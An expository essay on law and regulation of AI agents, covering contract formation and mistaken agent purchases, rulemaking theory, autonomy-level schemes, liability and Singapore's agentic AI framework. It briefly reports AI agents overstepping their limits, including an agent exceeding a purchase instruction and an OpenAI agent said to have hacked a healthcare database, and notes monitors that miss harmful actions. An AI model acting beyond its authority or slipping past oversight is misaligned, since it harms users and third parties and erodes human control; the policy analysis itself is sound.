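The right to cancel in the first row protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's machine. To use it, Tom would have to notify the shop promptly and return the chairs unused. Shops can easily prevent such claims with a confirmation screen, which the drafters wanted to encourage.

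The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* extends this right to purchases that an AI agent makes without giving its user a chance to correct errors. That reading is hard to reconcile with the text, which covers only an error "made by the individual". According to the drafters' comments, the general law of mistake governs a machine's own errors. Tom might have a stronger claim if the shop had supplied the agent and he had mistyped the number into it, because he would then have made the error while dealing with the shop's machine.

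The third row may become the most useful. The Forum describes new payment protocols that let a merchant see how much an agent may buy. If Tom's agent sent a limit of ten chairs, and the shop had agreed to check such limits but didn't, Tom could argue that the shop had skipped a procedure for detecting errors. No court seems to have tested this argument, and the section covers errors in transmission, so a judge might decide it doesn't apply to an order that arrived exactly as the agent sent it.

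Tom could still argue mistake. American courts usually release a party from a contract over a one-sided mistake only if the mistake is serious, the party did not bear the risk of it, and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A court might well find that Tom accepted the risk when he let software shop unsupervised. If it did not, the outcome would depend largely on whether the clerk noticed that a small club was ordering ten times as many chairs as usual.

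If the seller is also an agent, no person is there to notice a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in 2020 in *Quoine v B2C2*. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold Ether at about 250 times the market rate to customers whose side was also automated. The exchange reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to. The majority considered whether the programmer who wrote the seller's software knew of the mistake, and found no such knowledge. The judges relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same result.

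On that approach, Tom's position gets worse as the shop automates more. A programmer who wrote the shop's ordering software last year knew nothing about Tom's club. A shop that uses a language model has no deterministic program, so a court would have to look elsewhere for the shop's knowledge.

### What the Act left open

The Act settled that contracts between machines are valid and that the machines' users are the parties, but not what happens when an agent goes beyond its instructions. In the comments, an employee's order counts as the employer's if the employee acted "pursuant to authority", and a computer's order counts if it follows inventory data within set parameters. The comments give no example of a computer that goes outside those parameters.

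The law has detailed rules for human agents who exceed their instructions. If Tom had sent an assistant to buy ten chairs and the assistant bought 100, Tom would owe the money only if he had given the seller reason to believe the assistant could buy that many, or if he accepted the purchase afterwards. He could also recover his loss from the assistant. With software, there is no assistant to blame or sue, so Tom may be worse off than if he had sent a person.

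*A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, who drafted the standard modern summary of American agency law. DeMott insists that an AI agent is a tool and not a legal agent, because agency is a relationship between two persons. But she thinks courts could borrow the idea of apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably rely on an agent's power to act. Mik replies that the idea may be redundant, since the user of a tool is liable anyway, and that customers of an online shop seldom see its bot as separate from the company.

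Mik's reply works for a company that deploys a bot. Tom needs the other half of the doctrine, which limits what a principal owes, and the tool principle has no such limit.

DeMott also notes that agency law treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows. Under that rule, the chair shop would have known whatever its software knew, which could rescue Tom. Mik doubts that courts can extract "knowledge" from the weights of a neural network. That worry is fair in general, but Tom's past orders would be in an ordinary database.

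The Act also does little for people who are not parties to the contract. In Stern and Greenwood's hypothetical, a bot gives a customer's address to a stranger, which is a privacy matter rather than a contract matter. The Act also does not divide the loss between Tom and the company that made his agent. Providers try to do that in their terms of service, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may find a disclaimer unconscionable if it puts the whole loss on the user.

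### The UN model law of 2024

A quarter of a century later, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) wrote the Model Law on Automated Contracting with AI in mind. The law grew out of a 2018 Czech proposal to monitor smart contracts and AI. The General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution recommending the law (UN General Assembly, *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024). A model law takes legal effect only in countries that enact it.

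The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with its model law still describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own. The model law covers systems that are "deterministic or non-deterministic", so there is no need to argue about whether it includes programs that learn. A contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take that action, even if the result is unexpected.

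The main addition is an optional article on unexpected actions. It would stop the seller from relying on the order for 100 chairs only if Tom could not reasonably have expected the order and the seller knew, or should have known, that he did not expect it. If the agent's provider had warned Tom that it sometimes gets quantities wrong, the seller could argue that he should have expected the error, though the guide acknowledges that users may not understand such warnings. A shop that supplies hotels regularly gets orders for 100 chairs, so it would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

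The article therefore gives Tom about as much protection as the American law of mistake, but states it more clearly. Sellers can exclude the article by agreement, whereas no contract can remove the American right to cancel after a slip.

UNCITRAL's working group considered adding a rule on how to establish what a party knew or intended when a machine acted for it, but dropped the idea and left the matter to judges. The problem in *Quoine* is therefore as unresolved under the model law as under the Act of 1999.

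### Cases and official guidance

Few disputes about what AI agents buy have reached the courts. The best-known case about a company's bot is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal answered that the airline "is responsible for all the information on its website" (quoted in Helms, Krieser and Wolf, 2024, *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts*). The passenger won compensation for negligent misrepresentation, so the case supports the tool principle, though it did not concern the formation of a contract.

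The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* reaches the same result by comparing AI agents to employees instead. A business answers for its agent as it would for an employee, even if another company built the agent. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) presents it as aimed partly at such agents.

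The British guidance protects consumers from a company's agent, but Tom's problem is with his own agent. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that banks and merchants treat a purchase by a customer's AI agent as one the customer authorised. It found only one card provider, American Express, that offered protection against an agent's mistaken purchases.

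### Why the rule lasted

The formation rule has needed very little revision. The Maine Legislature's *§9414. Automated transaction* still uses the drafters' wording on contracts between electronic agents. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced seven new projects, none of which concerned AI agents or a revision of the Act.

One reason is that the rule is short and general. It depends on whether a person reviewed the transaction, not on how the program works, so it avoided the problem that the American foot-brake requirement ran into. It also rests on the old principle that people answer for the tools they use. The owner of a vending machine, for example, has to honour its sales without watching them. UNCITRAL kept the principle when it reconsidered the question with AI in view, although it was building on its own earlier texts.

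Another reason is that the drafters left the difficult cases to the law of mistake, so little in the Act could go out of date.

Sceptics think the rule has survived because hardly anyone has challenged it. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* still called the question "wide open". Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* predicts that mistaken purchases will cause the first real conflicts. UNCITRAL found that businesses were using automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk deals or under agreed frameworks. Many shopping agents still ask their users to confirm a purchase. Buyers may also deal with small losses by returning the goods, so the small number of lawsuits does not prove that errors are rare.

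The sceptics are right about attribution but not about validity. Online shops have relied on the validity of automated contracts for more than 25 years, across an enormous number of sales, and that part of the rule has held up. The part that attributes an electronic agent's actions to the party using it has been tested less severely. For most of those years, that party was a business, which chose its software and could spread the cost of errors over many customers. With shopping agents, the same principle puts the loss on a customer who cannot inspect the software and may never have seen the order.

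Delaware is considering a bigger change. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a proposed type of corporate entity for AI agents. If such an entity could own assets and make contracts as companies do, it, rather than the user, might be liable for an agent's purchases. That would help Tom but leave the shop with a claim against an entity that might have no money.

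Replacing the tool principle everywhere would take legislation in 49 states, and in the meantime sellers who trade across state lines would object to rules that differ from state to state. Smaller corrections are easier because judges made most of the law of mistake. A court could hold that a shop had reason to know of the mistake if it ignored a purchase limit sent with the order. Tom could then return the other ninety chairs without any change to the Act.

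## Writing rules ahead of the technology or amending them step by step

The American rule on electronic contracts long predates today's AI agents and has needed little revision. It is an example of anticipatory rulemaking, which means writing rules for a technology before it is widely used. The alternative is incremental rulemaking, in which officials amend existing rules in small steps as they gain experience. Scholars have debated the two approaches since the 1950s, mostly with other technologies in mind, and much of the debate is about which mistakes are easier to undo.

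### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the central difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, officials can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. California faced this problem with Tesla. The company's supervised driving software fell below the state's permit threshold, and many customers already had it when officials reconsidered.

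Collingridge expected forecasts of a technology's effects to fail, so he advised officials to prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply.

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom defended making policy in small steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). An official who tried to find the best policy from first principles would have to rank every value at stake and predict the result of every option, which nobody can do. Lindblom observed that officials instead compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy. They know roughly how the current policy works, so they only have to predict the effect of the change, and they can easily reverse a small mistake. People who disagree about aims can also often agree on a particular step.

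The policy scholar Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that amending policy step by step works only if the present policy is tolerable and the problem changes slowly. An autopilot that takes on a little more of the flying meets those conditions. A driverless taxi does not, because even if legislators remove a driver's duties one at a time, nobody is in the car to perform the duties that remain.

Step-by-step amendments also have to come often enough to keep up with the technology. The law professor Gary Marchant and others call the law's tendency to fall behind technology the pacing problem. Marchant argues that it happens because statutes are static and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. In a 2020 article, he wrote that existing agencies "lack the legal authority, expertise, and resources" to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively.

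Some scholars think agencies should respond to a new technology with warnings and informal guidance, which the law professor Tim Wu calls "threats", because binding rules may come too soon. Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, replied that this caution can harden into a weak default that lasts until a tragedy or another shock. His example is the FDA, which relied on threats over computerised medical devices from the late 1980s and let those threats become outdated during a computer revolution. He contrasts it with the Federal Communications Commission, which began with threats about internet service and soon wrote binding rules. An agency worried about acting too early could experiment with when a rule starts and how long it lasts.

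Later events have weakened one half of this comparison. A court struck down the main parts of the communications agency's rules in 2014. The agency adopted stricter ones in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and another court struck those down in 2025. Binding rules are not necessarily more stable than guidance when the political parties disagree about them. FDA has since loosened its strict 2022 guidance on clinical software fairly quickly. Cortez's warning therefore probably applies best to guidance that is too lax, because the people harmed by lax guidance are less organised than companies.

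### The case against early rules

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues strongly that legislators should do less. Legislators who act early have to guess how a technology will develop, and they may lock in early designs or protect the large companies that help write the rules. Dickinson would rely mainly on the general law of contract, negligence and fraud, which courts adapt case by case, and would keep legal change "rare, modest, and general". *Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* (2010) argues more mildly that regulators should hold back more when a technology is less mature.

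The American statute on electronic contracts supports half of Dickinson's case. It is modest and general, as he recommends, but its drafters wrote it early. Dickinson also argues that agencies now have such heavy procedures that they can no longer update their rules. This is a good reason to fear a wrong early rule, but the same procedures would also delay the first rule of an agency that waits.

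The usual example of a bad early rule is Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, the "red flag law". *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, uses it as a warning against early rules for generative AI. The Act required a person carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle, warn riders, and help with any horses. AEI argues that this kept vehicles to walking pace and guarded against a danger that engines rarely posed. It adds that after Parliament repealed the rule in 1896, more people were hurt because they had never seen a fast car and were slow to get out of the way.

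Parliament wrote the 1865 Act for heavy steam traction engines that were already hauling farm machinery on the roads, not in anticipation of cars. An Act of 1861 had limited the engines to 10 miles an hour, or 5 in towns, and the new Act cut the limits to 4 and 2. Most of these engines were slow, so the limits restricted their owners much less than they would later restrict motorists. The walker's duties show that Parliament feared bolting horses, whereas AEI assumes its main worry was that an engine would escape its driver.

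In 1878 Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag and let the person walking in front of a locomotive stay only 20 yards ahead. Petrol cars did not reach Britain until the mid-1890s, when the law treated them as locomotives and subjected them to the same walker and speed limits. In 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons and raised their limit to 14 miles an hour, which officials cut to 12. The rule held back cars in Britain for only a few years, although it may have discouraged British inventors before that. AEI gives no accident figures for its claim about what happened after the repeal.

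The red flag law is better evidence of the danger of keeping an old rule for a different machine. In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer (2026), who works in cyber security, compares the law to human review of AI. He argues that reviewing every decision before it takes effect would hold software to human speed. He would rely instead on testing, live monitoring and automatic cut-outs, and keep human review for the few decisions that seriously affect a person.

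The person walking ahead of the vehicle was useful while the roads were full of nervous horses. Whether human reviewers are still useful depends on how well their substitutes work, and monitors such as the one for Anthropic's coding agent still miss some of the actions they should stop.

### When writing early pays

The choice between writing a rule early and waiting depends heavily on how fast officials can amend it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wrong early rule costs society $10 million a year until officials amend it, while a right one costs nothing. A regulator who waits five years learns enough to write the right rule, but the lack of a rule costs $4 million a year in the meantime, or $20 million in total. Even a wrong early rule therefore costs less than waiting if officials amend it in under two years.

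Let *p* be the chance that the early rule is right and *A* the number of years an amendment takes. The expected loss from writing the rule early is then (1 − *p*) × 10 × *A*, which is less than 20 whenever *p* is greater than 1 − 2/*A*.

| Years to amend a wrong rule | Cost if the early rule is wrong | Writing early pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 percent |
| 3 | 30 | 33 percent |
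| 5 | 50 | 60 percent |
| 10 | 100 | 80 percent |

If an amendment takes two years, writing a rule early is no worse than waiting, even if the rule is certain to be wrong. If it takes ten years, as amending the American brake rule already has, writing early makes sense only if the regulator is right at least four times out of five.

The most doubtful assumption is that a regulator who waits will get the rule right. Suppose the later rule can also be wrong and also takes ten years to amend. Waiting is then better only if the five years of experience raise the chance of getting the rule right by more than 20 percentage points, for example from 50 to 80 percent.

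Slow procedures may also delay the first rule. If writing it takes ten years no matter when the regulator starts, both choices include the same ten years without a rule, and the threshold stays at 80 percent.

The calculation treats the yearly costs as constant, but a rule that blocks driverless cars costs almost nothing before anyone can build them and a great deal once factories are ready. This favours writing rules early, because there is time to correct them before they do much damage. The calculation also assumes that officials notice a wrong rule on the first day, and it ignores discounting.

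The largest omission is that the two kinds of harm differ in how reversible they are. A company can make up some of the sales it loses to a bad ban, but nobody can undo a death that a rule would have prevented. Officials will also tend to hear more about the 10 than about the 4, because companies complain about bans more readily than victims complain about missing rules.

### Rules with an end date

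Any provision that speeds up amendment makes early rules less risky. An expiry clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. A review clause requires officials to reassess the rule by a set date but leaves it in force. In the calculation, an expiry date after three years would cut the cost of a wrong rule from 100 to 30, if someone actually reconsidered the rule then.

The red flag law shows that this may not happen. Parliament passed it as a temporary measure, then renewed it every year in a bill that also extended many unrelated laws, including the one that introduced the secret ballot. American states had mixed results with a more ambitious version. In 1976 Colorado passed the first "sunset" law, which closes state agencies automatically unless the legislature renews them. About 35 states followed, and around a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because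 the reviews took so much of legislators' time. Texas has kept its law since 1977. A commission with its own staff does the reviews, and the legislature has abolished dozens of agencies.

Expiry works better when a lapse would hurt the people who have to agree on the renewal. FDA's power to charge fees to drug and device companies expires every five years. The agency needs the money to pay its reviewers, and the companies need the reviews, so they negotiate in good time. Congress often uses the renewal to change other rules. The 2012 renewal let makers of novel low-risk devices apply directly for De Novo review, the route that IDx-DR later took to market. The drawback is that each renewal gives the companies leverage over their regulator.

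Review clauses are weaker, because the rule continues whether or not anyone reviews it. Since 2015, British ministers have generally had to include a review requirement in regulations on business, but the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's impact assessments, has complained that departments miss many of the reviews.

Planned adaptive regulation goes further by committing an agency to collect evidence and revise its rule on a schedule. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality limits every five years with advice from an independent scientific panel. The agency lowered its annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024. It has often missed its deadlines, but citizens can sue, and courts have then set new ones. A schedule for rules on AI agents would probably need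 a similar right to sue, or officials would postpone the review whenever they were busy.

There is good evidence that revisiting old rules is worthwhile. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied medical devices that the FDA had moved to lighter regulation. New products became better and more numerous, especially from smaller firms, and prices fell. Severe adverse events did not increase, and they declined for mature technologies and where companies faced more liability. Because these were established types of device, the study supports loosening rules after experience more than starting without them.

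### Sandboxes and conditional permits

A regulatory sandbox lets a regulator learn before committing to a rule. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known one in 2016, for financial technology. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020) that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering it. That measures investors' confidence, but it does not show whether customers were safer or whether the regulator wrote better rules as a result. The benchmarks in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals leave similar questions unanswered.

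Conditional permits let a regulator adjust the limits for each company, as California now does for driverless cars. But case-by-case approval can be too slow. Democracy Journal's *Fewer Faster Smarter* describes Amazon's request to test delivery drones. By the time the Federal Aviation Administration gave permission, the approved drones were obsolete, and Amazon was testing newer designs abroad. An agency can reduce this problem by approving a range of conduct, such as flights below a certain height by drones under a certain weight, instead of a particular machine.

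Developers may change an AI agent's model or tools every few weeks, so permission for a particular version would quickly be out of date.

### Autonomy levels for AI agents

Several proposals for agents start with a scale like the one for driving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. For an agent that pays a building company's suppliers, the user might be the bookkeeper. At Level 1 the bookkeeper is an operator who decides what to pay, and the agent helps when asked. At Level 2 the bookkeeper and the agent are collaborators who divide the invoices between them. At Level 3 the agent plans the month's payments and consults the bookkeeper, perhaps about which supplier to pay first. At Level 4 the bookkeeper only approves certain actions, such as payments above $10,000. At Level 5 the bookkeeper can only read the log and switch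 the agent off.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can make even a very capable agent ask permission at every step. They propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting. The developer would submit evidence in an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, and the certifier would run its own tests. Such certification improves on SAE's scale, which depends on what the manufacturer intends.

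*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five levels and cites SAE's scale as proof that regulation can be based on levels. California's experience suggests caution, since a company could avoid the state's permits by describing its system as Level 2. If stricter duties for agents began at Level 5, a developer could likewise avoid them by adding an approval button and claiming Level 4. Feng and colleagues themselves list "meaningless rubber stamping" by bored approvers as an unsolved problem.

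Feng and colleagues sketch a test in which the certifier first lets the agent work alone and rates it Level 5 if it completes enough of the tasks. Otherwise, a person gives it increasing help until it succeeds. But the amount of help an agent needs largely measures its capability, which they want to keep separate from autonomy. A certifier would learn more by checking whether the agent stops and asks when it is supposed to.

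An agent's level is also a poor guide to how much damage it can do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator, which could run unsupervised all day without much risk. The payment agent would pay a forged $9,000 invoice without asking at either Level 4 or Level 5. A law based on levels would need a second measure of what the agent can access and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Competing scales also use the same terms differently. In one of the scales that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects, "consultant" is Level 2 and refers to the AI, while for Feng and colleagues it is Level 3 and refers to the user.

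*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the European think tank Interface, uses levels of autonomy to assign liability for harm. It draws lessons from the British vehicle Acts, which move responsibility from the person in the car to the company behind the software. At the lower levels, where an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, the user would remain mostly liable. At Level 5, the developers would bear more of the liability because the user has so little control. Level 3 is unclear, because responsibility starts to shift there in the brief's summary, while the main text still treats the user as in charge.

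The comparison is loose because the British Act has a single pass-or-fail test instead of a ladder of levels and requires official authorisation for each self-driving feature. Interface acknowledges that agents have no such authorisation, so users have to judge whether an agent is safe. It also acknowledged in 2025 that there was little evidence on how the British liability rules work, and the main scheme has still not started.

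Interface raises the best objection to its own proposal, which is that if less control always meant less liability, a careless company could protect itself by choosing the most autonomous agent available. The brief therefore keeps some responsibility on the user at every level of autonomy. This is sensible, but it leaves courts to decide how much.

Its suggestion to copy the British rule that insurers pay victims first may be easier to adopt than the levels. However, insurers would need accident records to set premiums, and victims would need to know whose agent had harmed them. Unlike a car with a number plate, an agent may carry nothing that identifies its owner.

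### Duties on the people who delegate

In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt, a lawyer, and deVadoss, an AI researcher, would attach legal duties to the decision to let an agent act without prior human review. It would not matter whether the payment agent is at Level 4 or 5. The building company would have to set the limits of the agent's authority before letting it pay anyone without review. Artzt and deVadoss would still require human review above certain thresholds, and the review would count only if the reviewer had the information, authority and time to stop the action before it did harm.

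This prevents much of the gaming that levels allow, because a company cannot escape its duties by relabelling its product. It suits businesses better than consumers, though. Someone who asks a shopping agent to buy ten chairs has also delegated authority, but cannot inspect the software or negotiate its limits. Artzt and deVadoss want contracts to divide responsibility explicitly where several companies are involved. Interface notes that downstream companies often end up with an unfair share of the responsibility because they have less bargaining power. A legislature could deal with this by making some duties impossible to sign away.

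Responsibility is also harder to assign in long chains of agents. The company's agent might hire another firm's agent to check bank details, and that second agent, which the company never chose, might approve a fraudulent account. The most natural answer is that the company remains responsible for whatever its own agent delegated, but it would need records of each handover to recover its loss from the other firm.

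Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, relies instead on courts and negligence law, which is closer to what Dickinson recommends. American judges sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand to decide whether someone was negligent. Under this formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*.

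Suppose the building company makes 1,000 large payments a year and could confirm each by telephone for $20, a total of $20,000. A misdirected payment would lose $50,000. If the agent misdirects one payment in 1,000, the expected loss is $50,000 a year and skipping the calls is negligent. If it misdirects one in 10,000, the expected loss is $5,000 and the company may reasonably skip them. The expected loss equals the cost of the calls at an error rate of one in 2,500, and at present the company would have little idea whether the agent's rate is higher or lower than that.

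Htin, an AI governance lawyer, would therefore require companies to report failures to a central database, from which courts could estimate such probabilities. Deployers would have to design the work so that people can really supervise it, and train those supervisors on how the system fails. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume its developer was negligent unless the developer proved it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

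The presumption would help victims, who rarely have access to the evidence. But NIST's framework describes a process and has no pass mark, so a developer could document every step and still release a dangerous agent. Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, under which developers pay even if they were careful. He thinks strict liability would burden innovation and hurt open-source developers. But strict liability would spare courts from deciding what careful oversight of an opaque model looks like. Under either rule, the law acts after the harm, often years later, as in the Benavides case.

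### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore chose a middle course between legislating early and leaving the matter to courts. In January 2026 its government published a framework for companies that deploy AI agents. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls the framework a "living document". Compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The minister, Josephine Teo, has said that earlier risk frameworks mostly assumed a human would stay involved in decisions, Fintech News Singapore reports.

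The current version, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA)'s *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), appeared in May, four months after the first, and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously supervise every agent. It advises companies to require approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and to restrict the tools and data an agent can use. It also says that an agent should generally not have wider permissions than the person who authorises it, and that the company should record the delegation. That record would provide much of the evidence required by Artzt and deVadoss's duties.

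IMDA uses a four-step version of Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, but when assessing risk it also considers how serious an error would be and whether anyone could reverse it. One of its case studies is Dayos, a software company that sorted its internal IT requests on this basis. Dayos's AI agent handles the 60 percent of requests that the company considers minor and fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. The agent diagnoses another 30 percent but needs an engineer's approval to act, and it does not work on the riskiest 10 percent.

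The example also shows how easily a company can misjudge reversibility. Dayos puts password resets and access requests in the lowest category, although an engineer who revokes an impostor's access cannot take back information the impostor has already read.

IMDA also advises companies to track how often reviewers reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, since few rejections may mean that nobody is checking. A low rejection rate is a useful warning sign, but it is a poor test of reviewers when the agent is rarely wrong. If an agent is wrong in 1 percent of its proposals, a perfect reviewer has a 37 percent chance of finding nothing to reject in the first 100. Planting known errors would distinguish that reviewer from one who approves everything.

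The main objection, which Cortez also made to agency threats, is that voluntary guidance can become permanent. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, asked what would lead the government to make the framework enforceable in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that companies should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review and that it would keep monitoring, but it did not say what would lead it to make the framework enforceable. In a July answer to another member, MDDI (2026) said that the need for regulation depends on how companies use the technology, the harm it may cause, and whether existing laws deal with that harm. It described voluntary guidelines as a source of feedback for later policy.

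Cortez expected that regulators would usually need a shock to change their first position. One came in 2026, when an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database. Tan (2026) reports in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that when Singapore's ministers were asked about it in October, they maintained that existing rules apply to agents, while reviewing how to strengthen them. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the government released a kit for testing agents a week later.

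In November another member, Tin Pei Ling, proposed a national registry where anyone could verify an agent's identity and what it may do. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that the government supported the aim but had not decided whether a registry was necessary. Singapore's financial regulator is developing a system to check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. A government technology agency is building an internal register of public-sector agents and the officers responsible for them.

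Singapore has revised its guidance faster than any of the American agencies amended their binding rules, and mistakes in voluntary guidance do little damage. But a company that ignores the guidance faces no penalty until an agent causes harm and somebody sues. The government could keep most of the flexibility and still answer Lim's question by setting a date for deciding which parts should become binding and publishing the evidence it will use. It could sensibly start with irreversible actions, because MDDI has already told companies not to allow them without human review.
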